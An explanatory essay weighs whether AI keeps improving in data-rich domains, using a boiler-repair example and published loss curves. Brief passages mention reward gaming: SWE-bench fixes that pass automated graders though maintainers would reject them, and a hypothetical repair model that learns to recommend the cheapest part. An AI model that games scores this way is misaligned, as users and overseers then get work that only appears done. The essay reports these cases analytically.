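# Can AI keep improving in real-world domains by learning patterns from data?

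## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program acquires a skill from examples. Older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict protein shapes all use machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the training datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

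A common argument holds that AI will keep getting better wherever such data is plentiful. Line by line, it runs like this:

1. The world has regularities. What happens in it follows patterns that recur.
2. A general learning system makes fewer errors as it gets more examples of those patterns.
3. Domains that are rich in data go on supplying examples. (A domain is a field of activity with its own tasks and its own data, such as coding, nursing or weather forecasting.)
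4. So AI will keep improving in those domains.

The argument depends on the world having regularities, which few people would deny. Those regularities must also show up in the data people record and last until someone uses the model.

In the claim about learning systems, "general" can describe either a method of learning or a finished model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on whether data shortages could hold AI back, illustrates the difference with board games. A network that has learned chess generalises badly to Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning method, can master both. If "general" describes the method, the argument covers any domain that has its own data. It supports expecting progress in a domain without data only if the finished model can also transfer skills from other domains.

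A domain can have billions of records and still not have "rich" data, because it may lack the records needed to learn the skill.

"Improving" could mean that a model's average error on a test falls, that the model does the job better, or that it becomes a better learner. Either of the first two can happen without the other. *tufazip* (He, 2026) summarises the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as how effectively a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. By that definition, a model could get better at a job every year because its developers feed it more examples, without becoming more intelligent.

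### How a model learns from examples

A firm that services household boilers might want an AI model to diagnose faults. The firm might have two million service records, each listing the boiler's model and age, the customer's complaint, any error code, and the part the engineer replaced.

A programmer could start writing rules for diagnosing a heating system. One rule might say that if the radiators heat up but the taps run cold, the diverter valve, which directs hot water between the two, may be faulty. Soon there are many rules, and some conflict. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) describes the same problem with photographs of cats: no programmer has identified what they all have in common, but neural networks can recognize cats without that information by learning from millions or billions of examples.

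A neural network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. They start at random values, so the first diagnoses are worthless. The training software gives the model everything in one record except which part was replaced, and the model assigns a probability to each possible part, such as 20 percent for the diverter valve, 50 percent for the pump, and the rest spread over other parts. The software then looks up the part the engineer replaced and computes an error. A common measure is surprisal, which Greene (2026) defines in *Compression and Intelligence* as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the true answer. If the engineer replaced the diverter valve, the error is −log₂(0.2), or about 2.3 bits. If the model had given that valve 80 percent, the error would have been about 0.3 bits. The loss is the average error over many records, and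 lower is better.

The standard procedure, gradient descent, then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the error slightly smaller, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. One record barely changes the weights, but after millions of rounds they hold patterns that nobody programmed in. In an image model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

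The model's score on the records it trained on means little, because a network with enough weights can memorise them. So the firm holds back some records from training, perhaps one in ten, and measures the loss on those. That loss shows whether the model has found patterns that hold for boilers outside its training data. The big AI companies test their models in the same way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines results that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published for 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster. Figures like these show that prediction improved on cases outside the training data, but they don't show why, since more data, larger models and better training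 methods can all lower the loss.

The firm tests its model on records it kept out of training, but these come from the same filing system as the training records, so both sets lack the same information. A model can therefore do well on the test and still do badly in a real kitchen.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next. Potter notes that one chunk of text can yield many examples if the software feeds in different portions of it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens, and the biggest models now train on tens of trillions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer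 of the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text. Better prediction allows better compression, because a token that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. The boiler firm could start with a pretrained model, which would already have processed installation manuals and forum threads about cold radiators, and continue the training on its own two million records.

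Reinforcement learning usually comes second. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and with teaching them to be helpful and honest assistants. What the model learns depends on the scores, which take longer to get for some tasks than for others. A program can run a piece of code and check the output in seconds, but to score a boiler diagnosis, someone has to fit the replacement part and wait to see whether the heating stays on.

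When a model is trained in two stages, its pretraining loss doesn't fully measure what it can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Loss can also fall without performance improving. As a boiler model's loss falls, it gets better at predicting which part the engineer replaced, but if engineers often replace the wrong part, it learns to predict the wrong part.

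### What rich data has to contain

A distribution is the mix of cases in a model's training or use, including how often each kind occurs. In the firm's records, winter breakdowns might outnumber summer ones four to one. Distribution shift occurs when the cases in use differ from those in training. The shift can be mild, as when a hard frost brings a rush of frozen drain pipes, a fault that appears in the records, but rarely. It is larger if the firm wins the contract for an estate full of boilers from a maker it has never dealt with, because hardly anything in the records applies directly. Leading general-purpose systems also have weaknesses of this sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

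Forethought credits Herbie Bradley, a writer on AI, with a useful division of data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. If quantity is short, developers need more data from the same distribution as the data they already have, such as more Wikipedia articles. If quality is short, they need data that demonstrates the same skills at a higher average level. They could add an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, or remove poor examples. If coverage is short, the existing data lacks some knowledge or skills altogether. One of Forethought's examples is a dataset that contains finished financial models in Excel but no record of how people built them.

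The boiler firm has plenty of data. A fault that turns up once in 100,000 visits appears about 20 times in its records, and ten times as many records would contain about 200 examples. More examples of this kind generally reduce a model's error, at a rate that researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws.

Failed repairs create a problem of data quality. When an engineer fits a part, the office closes the job. If the boiler breaks down again a week later, the office opens a new job with no link to the old one. The system therefore never records a repair as a failure, and the model learns from wrong diagnoses as though they were right. The held-out records contain the same mistakes, so the test score looks fine. Ten million more records would not help, but linking each job to the next visit at the same address would, and it would require no new visits.

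The essay *most algorithmic progress is data progress* uses "quality" more broadly, to include how well data matches the specific tasks people want a model to perform. It argues that a model of GPT-4's size would do substantially worse on every benchmark if it were trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3. This is a conjecture, because probably nobody has trained such a model, as the essay concedes. Bradley would count some of this matching as coverage.

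The firm's records also have gaps in coverage. The firm services a single brand, so the records include none of the faults peculiar to other makers' boilers. Each record gives only the complaint and the replaced part. It leaves out what the engineer observed, such as the colour of the flame, the noise from the pump and the meter readings, and the order in which she ruled things out. The missing brands are the easier gap to fill because another firm may have records to sell, whereas quite possibly nobody has ever written down the inspections.

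Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks most economic activity is in this position. He argues that for most tasks, the text models learn from contains writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it, and he likens this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is his main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Boiler manuals and repair forums would be commentary in his sense, though they are useful. willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, calls coverage the binding constraint on automating the economy, and asserts that the leading models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had the same coverage there. The essay does not test this claim. Its observation that systems lag where data is private, expensive, undigitised or non-existent fits the boiler firm's troubles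 better.

Bradley's breakdown leaves out whether the data is representative, meaning that its cases occur in about the same proportions as they do where the model will be used. Suppose that of every 100 callouts for "no heating" in the firm's records, only 10 turn out to be low water pressure, because most householders top up the water themselves and never ring. The firm then puts its model into a phone app, which people open before they have tried anything. Among them the figure might be 50 in 100. Going by the complaint alone, the model would still put low pressure at about 10 percent, and would send people to buy pumps they do not need. The records contain thousands of correctly diagnosed low-pressure cases, but the people who rang the firm differ from those who use the app, which is a case of what statisticians call selection bias. More records from the same customers would only give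 a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Forethought defines quantity as more data from the same distribution, which leaves open whether that distribution matches the one the model will face in use.

### Four views of the argument

The data-scaling view is that general learning on rich data is enough for continued improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a similar position in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he describes most AI methods as ways of using a predictor trained on a very large corpus. Reed takes the real-world-practice view, that most domains are not rich in the data that matters and only deploying AI in them can produce it. Forethought's essay takes the efficient-learning view, that better learning methods will make small amounts of data sufficient. The missing-structure view is that learning patterns from data, however much there is, will not be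 enough without built-in concepts, causal models or some other kind of reasoning.

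## The view that general learning on large data is enough

The data-scaling view predates chatbots. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued that people who study language should stop hoping for theories as elegant as those of physics and use the huge amounts of text on the web. They noted that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. Their main evidence came from speech recognition and machine translation, where "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models". They attributed these successes to the available data, not to the tasks being easy. People translate documents and caption broadcasts every day for their own reasons, so programs could learn from a large existing record of finished work.

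Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but each time, programs that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computers got faster. Sutton wrote more about computing power than about data, and his lesson covers programs that learn by playing against themselves as well as those that learn from the web.

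The essayist Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3 appeared. The hypothesis is that developers already have a suitable kind of network, and that training larger ones on more data will produce more sophisticated behaviour. This would happen because such behaviour is the easiest way for a network to reduce its error across everything it has to predict. Halevy and his colleagues had wanted a record of each task, but Gwern thought one model could learn many tasks from a single enormous body of text, since people's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and knowledge of what other people want.

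In the current version of this view, Pachocki argues that if most AI methods are ways of using one trained predictor, anyone who wants to follow AI's progress should track how fast such predictors, which he also calls compressors, improve.

### From prediction to understanding

Gwern and Pachocki both rely on an equivalence between prediction and compression that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Suppose two people hold copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a document. She doesn't have to send every word in full. She can send just enough bits to pick out the true word from the model's guesses, and the better the guesses, the fewer she needs. Greene writes the total for a document of T tokens as

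L = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each term is the surprisal of one token, given the tokens before it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, gets within a couple of bits of this total on long documents. The loss is L divided by T, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the compressed file. Compression also implies prediction, because a program that compresses a document to L bits has in effect assigned it a probability of 2^−L.

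The best way to compress a record is often to model whatever produced it. A printed table of ten years of high tides at one harbour has about 7,000 entries. A zip program can save some space by finding repeated digits, but a program that calculates tides from the motions of the moon and sun can save far more, because it needs to store only a few constants and small corrections for the weather. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 reasoned this way. They held that a model that predicts unseen data well has discovered structure in it, and they appealed to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of learning that favours the shortest programs able to reproduce the data.

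Gwern asked where the last gains in prediction come from. For example, a thread on a boiler forum might end with "it turned out to be the diverter". A model that has learned only how often words occur might assign "diverter" one chance in a million, a surprisal of about 20 bits. Once it has learned some grammar, the chance might rise to one in 10,000 (13 bits). If it also picks up the topic, it can narrow the options to boiler parts, with perhaps one chance in 20 for the right one (4.3 bits). To do better still, it has to use the complaint at the top of the thread, that the radiators are hot and the taps run cold. A model that uses this information the way an engineer does might assign the right part a probability of 80 percent, which lowers the surprisal to 0.3 bits.

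Grammar and topic are easy to learn because they help with nearly every sentence. Gwern argued that the remaining errors are mistakes like predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or losing track of whether a character is alive. A model can remove such errors only by getting the facts and the reasoning right. They also barely affect the average loss. If one token in 200 is like "diverter", saving four bits on each of them lowers the loss by just 0.02 bits per token. This may be why small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does, as Weights & Biases reports.

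The argument shows that understanding would lower the loss, but a particular fall in loss could have another cause. A model could save the same 0.02 bits by getting better at indentation or at guessing surnames. The argument also doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

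### The companies' loss records

Until November 2026, outsiders had little data to test the argument because the leading companies rarely published their losses. Pachocki then released OpenAI's losses as log-perplexity, which is the loss calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.40 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, and their average, the loss, is 2.6. If the previous paragraph was about a sweet shop in Bruges, a better model might use that context to raise the probability of "chocolate" to 0.50, which would lower the last number to 0.69 and the loss to 1.5.

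Code is more predictable than conversation, so models have lower losses on OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model that assigned the right token a 37 percent probability every time would have a loss of 0.99, and at 47 percent the loss would be 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

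How soon that might happen depends on which part of the record one extrapolates. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, excluded OpenAI's latest internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the rate before February 2026 (0.022 a year), but about five months at the later rate (0.156 a year).

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, traces the curve from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is sharply lower, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Because each company tests on its own code, the slopes of the two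 companies' curves are comparable but their levels are not.

These curves fit the data-scaling view's claim that prediction keeps improving, and Raschka reads OpenAI's as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau. They are weaker evidence that more data is the reason, because both plot loss only against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. 机器之心 cites Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far less, though people often assume they took more. Better methods or better-chosen data may therefore account for much of the recent fall in loss.

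### Progress without better prediction

Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The models still became much more capable over that period. He attributes nearly all of that progress, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, to training after pretraining and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki himself notes that such reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss.

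oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models from those years. The capability score is a composite that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The mismatch was smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

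This is consistent with Sutton's version of the view, because reinforcement learning is a general method and reasoning at length is a kind of search. It weakens the claim that predicting recorded data is enough, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, which web text doesn't supply.

Raschka defends pretraining by arguing that it gives a model its knowledge, while later training lets the model access that knowledge and the surrounding software lets the model use it. If so, reinforcement learning on a poor base model wouldn't get far. We can't settle this from the flat stretch, because nobody has published the results of OpenAI applying its latest reinforcement learning to a model as weak as GPT-3.5.

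The closest thing to a measurement is in Ivanov (2026), *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite of benchmarks. The formula uses only the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the finished model's release date, and it accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that pace (with a range of 35 to 75 percent) came without any improvement in prediction.

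Nearly half the pace still goes along with lower loss, which is a large share for a single measure. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the closed models of companies like OpenAI. The split is also rough, because the release date in his formula stands in for everything else that changed. In principle, a model could even be very capable with a very high loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss because it gives some true tokens a probability of zero, but could still have any level of ability.

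### The dispute over the bend in 2026

Several people doubt that the steep fall since February, the most striking part of OpenAI's record, means what it seems to. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but accepts that he could be.

One possible source of error is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. Suppose a file of code has 300 tokens under the old tokeniser and a model's errors on it add up to 270, so its loss, the average error per token, is 0.90. If the new tokeniser splits the same file into 280 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well gets a loss of 0.96. An uncorrected change in this direction would hide some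 improvement in 2024. It would make the trend before 2026 look too flat and so exaggerate the bend, but it wouldn't produce the fall that came afterwards.

Ord also objects that the test consists of code, and developers have been training recent models with more emphasis on code. Loss on code could then fall faster than loss in general. Raschka, who doesn't dispute the curve, lists the share of code in the training mix among the ordinary sources of gains in pretraining. Ivanov's data partly addresses the objection. He measured loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed with the choice of text. However, he could check only downloadable models, and the correlations were weaker between some of the individual datasets. The loss of Anthropic's November model also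 drops sharply on different code, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects a quirk of its test set. But because Anthropic also tests on code, its curve can't resolve Ord's objection.

Another explanation is that the fall is real but isn't a new trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then succeeded with a model known as Spud. Spud appeared around March 2026, almost exactly at METR's bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had spare computing power, which gw thinks it used for a few larger training runs in quick succession. gw argues that METR should have treated this explanation as the default hypothesis, but doesn't insist that it is true.

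If gw is right, there has been no recent acceleration to project forward, and the average over the whole record is a better guide than either of METR's two slopes. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, or about 0.06 a year, and on this view it would keep falling at about that rate.

Something similar may have happened with capability scores. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's best models separately. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic in late 2025. Many people attribute the second speed-up to AI agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

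A sevenfold speed-up in the improvement of OpenAI's prediction loss has not brought a matching speed-up in broad capability scores, which is a problem for anyone who equates loss with intelligence. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers published a note on December 5 suggesting a possible reason, which is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. In a loss test, a model must predict the next token without working anything out first, whereas on a benchmark it may write thousands of tokens before it answers. METR calls this explanation a hypothesis and says the note was less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

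### Rich domains and sparse ones

For code, the evidence supports the data-scaling view fairly well. Two companies, using separate models and separate tests, have found that prediction improved over several years, and neither curve shows a floor yet. Loss on code also seems to reflect ability beyond code, since the OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 on code was the one that began to do important mathematics. But mathematics resembles code in that people have written a great deal of it down, the written proof is the work itself, and a computer can often check the answer.

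A loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's codebase doesn't measure ability in nursing or boiler repair, because neither is in the test. A broader test might not help, because an average weights each domain by its share of the tokens. Suppose boiler diagnoses made up one token in a million, and a model went from knowing only the usual parts to diagnosing like an engineer, saving four bits on each of those tokens. The average loss would fall by only 0.000004 bits, so the curve would look the same as if the model had never improved at diagnosing boilers.

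Some direct evidence indicates that models do better where data is plentiful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found this for languages. The research that *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reviews found a similar pattern for vocabulary, with models tending to be more accurate on tests whose words are more common in the training data. Performance may also depend on what later training covers. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capabilities as reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have sped up because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of set-up.

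The argument from prediction to understanding has the same limit. Working out what is wrong with a boiler helps a model predict text only if both the symptoms and the fault appear in that text. If nobody wrote the symptoms down, better reasoning about them doesn't lower the loss, so training on that text does nothing to develop that reasoning. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had pointed out the practical problem in 2009. Marking the parts of speech in a sentence is easier than translating it, but people don't do it in their ordinary work, so researchers who wanted examples had to pay experts to make them.

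## The view that AI must practise in the real world

Paying experts for examples is one way to fill a gap in the record. Reed thinks that for most kinds of work this won't be enough, and that AI will have to work in the world before it gets good at the work. He wrote *The Goodhart Singularity* in May 2026 against a popular forecast. On that forecast, AI companies first automate their own research, and the automated researchers then make AI superhuman at everything else within months, without leaving the data centre. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but more slowly and by another route. His argument has three steps:

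1. A model becomes good at a task by practising it.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have nothing for a model to practise on, because the data does not exist.
3. Simulations can't supply the missing data, so it has to come from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed infers the need for practice from how uneven AI's abilities are. He notes that AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while it was nowhere near able to practise law and consistently lost at noughts and crosses. If models had a single general intelligence that grew with each release, their skills should rise roughly together. He also notes that companies now add skills through reinforcement learning in purpose-built practice environments. Mechanize, which builds them, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure. If skill spread easily from task to task, companies would hardly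 need to fix failures one at a time.

Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than this suggests, but he thinks the companies would have shown it by now if it did. His argument relies on the absence of published evidence, and the companies publish little about their training.

### Descriptions of work and records of work

Reed uses a comparison with chess commentary to show what he thinks is missing. The record of a chess game lists every move in order and the result, so a learner can take any position and see what the player did next and who won. A commentator might write that White has pressure on the queenside, without giving the position or a move. A model trained on a million columns like that could probably write a good one but might still play badly.

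His test case is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. He finds that Claude writes compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at it. He says this is because its training favours advice that looks good over strategies that win. "LLMs relate to most tasks as McKinsey does to running a company," he writes. This is one person's impression of one game, and he offers no measurements.

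Reed sees a gap even in coding, where the work itself is text, because excellent coding agents still can't fully replace a software engineer. A code repository contains the program but usually not the phone call in which the customer explained what she wanted.

To show how unusual code is, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed but researchers had the same computing power. There would be no public code to learn from, so companies would have to pay people to write it. He guesses that this would take tens of billions of hours of labour. At about 2,000 working hours a year, 20 billion hours is a year's work for ten million people. Reed claims that most kinds of work today have no such public data. He therefore doubts that better learning methods will help much, because even a method that needs a thousandth of the data can't learn without any.

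In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones uses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which they reveal only in practice. Hugh-Jones accepts that some tacit knowledge gets into text. For example, anyone who reads an internet forum for long enough picks up its culture, even though nobody has set it out. But he thinks much of the rest probably doesn't get in, especially in skilled physical work, negotiation and management.

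The distinction between describing work and recording it is also less clear than the chess example suggests. A forum thread about a broken boiler that starts with the symptoms and ends by naming the failed part records both a diagnosis and its result. Data on this kind of work is sparse and incomplete, but some exists, so it matters a great deal how much a learner can learn from a small amount.

People learn their jobs partly from books. A medical student reads for years, which makes her hospital training far shorter than it would otherwise be. No hospital would let her operate after reading alone, so the comparison supports Reed's view that practice is necessary, but not his view of how much is needed. Forethought expects better learning methods to bring that amount down to what a person needs, or less. Hugh-Jones warns that people need a fair amount too, since they spend years specialising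 and even a very clever person has much to learn after changing jobs.

### What a simulation leaves out

If the data doesn't exist, a company might try to simulate it. Reed's first objection is that a system shut in a data centre can't tell whether it is really improving. He cites SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, even though programming is among the easiest kinds of work to check. An isolated system would have no maintainers to consult, so its scores would keep rising while its usefulness outside lagged further behind. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which describes this problem: a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

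His other objection, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Suppose the boiler firm wants to know how many customers would buy a repair plan at £12 a month. No database contains the number, because most customers have never considered the question. Some will decide when a neighbour's boiler breaks down, or when a rival firm offers a plan for £10, which it will do only if the first plan sells. People create the information as they act, so even an unlimited simulator would have nothing to copy.

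Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, but about five minutes into the game his plans no longer help him predict anything.

Some of what a market reveals already exists, scattered among millions of people. A householder may know that she would never pay for a repair plan, and a company could ask her. The argument is strong only for choices that people have yet to make. Even then, a human manager can't observe those choices in advance either. She relies on earlier launches, and a model could study more of them than she can. Hayek's point is therefore a better reason to doubt that an isolated AI could become superhuman at business than to doubt that it could become competent. It also has little bearing on diagnosing faults, because customers' preferences don't affect whether a stuck diverter valve leaves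 the taps cold.

Herbie Bradley, whose posts Reed credits with earlier versions of this view, warns against treating AI companies as "a black box separate from the world". Reed also takes from him the idea that tasks change as AI spreads. For example, once an app handles the easy boiler faults, engineers get called out only for the hard ones, and the old service records no longer match the job. If Bradley is right, one big effort to record everyone's work would not be enough, because the records would go out of date as companies used them.

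### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who also sides with Reed, spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rates them five out of ten at jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips, but he is more bothered that they don't improve. His human editors got better by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, whereas a model doesn't retain his corrections after the session ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

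In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and next week she will have some other small task. In Patel's view, building a training pipeline for each task would take more work than it saved.

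Patel expects a dramatic effect if models become able to learn on the job, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In June 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their clients, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

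Patel and Reed both expect AI to improve through wide use, but they disagree about what holds it back. Patel thinks the obstacle is how AI learns, because an AI that learned as people do would find enough to learn from in an ordinary working week. Reed thinks the first obstacle is a lack of real problems, because researchers need a varied set of them to tell which AIs learn well on the job.

In reply to Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. People notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust, and a model could do the same. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He suspects that some fine-tuning with a little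 reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody has made it into an easy-to-use product.

### Experience as a source of data

Silver and Sutton (2025) largely share Reed's diagnosis in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, but they are far more optimistic. David Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that AI companies have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They also think that imitating humans can make AI competent in many important subjects but probably not superhuman, since human data doesn't include proofs that nobody has found. They propose that AI learn instead from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting and observing what happens. The supply of this data grows as the agent improves, because a better agent reaches situations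 that a worse one never does.

The leading example from proponents of this view is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want to replace expert opinion with "grounded rewards", which are scores based on the consequences of an action. A cake recipe, for example, would be scored by someone who ate the cake, not by an expert who only read the recipe. If the expert's opinion sets the score, the agent can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton think agents that can act in the world will have plenty of consequences to measure, such as sales, exam results, error rates and energy use. A user would set a broad goal, such as getting fitter,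 and a neural network would combine measurements like heart rate and sleep into a score. If the user was unhappy, the network would change how it combined the measurements.

Little of this contradicts Reed. Silver and Sutton concede that reinforcement learning in simulators never carried over from games with exact rules to open-ended problems, and they expect agents to outgrow any fixed procedure for making synthetic data. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake".

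They disagree with Reed about how easily an agent can get a usable score. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the experience of deployed agents, supports Reed. It reports that agents in digital workspaces already accumulate vast amounts of experience, but that there is no automatic way to check whether an action achieved what the user wanted. The paper instead uses the refinements that users make to an agent's work. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) is an attempt to train agents without scores, using the results of their own actions. A boiler agent could learn in this way that bleeding a radiator lowers the system's pressure, but that does not settle whether bleeding it was the right thing to do.

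A score based on measured consequences can also be misleading. If the boiler firm rewarded its model for low repair costs, the model might learn to recommend the cheapest part every time. Silver and Sutton propose using users' complaints to correct the score, which should work where people notice the harm fairly soon.

The other difference is that a repair takes much longer to score than a proof. If the boiler firm needed ten years to accumulate its two million records, it would need 500 years to match AlphaProof's 100 million proofs. Five hundred firms of that size could do it in one year if they all used the same system and agreed to share the results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay, giving drug trials as an example, and suggest that it could naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Reed gives most weight to the delay and the need for everyone's cooperation.

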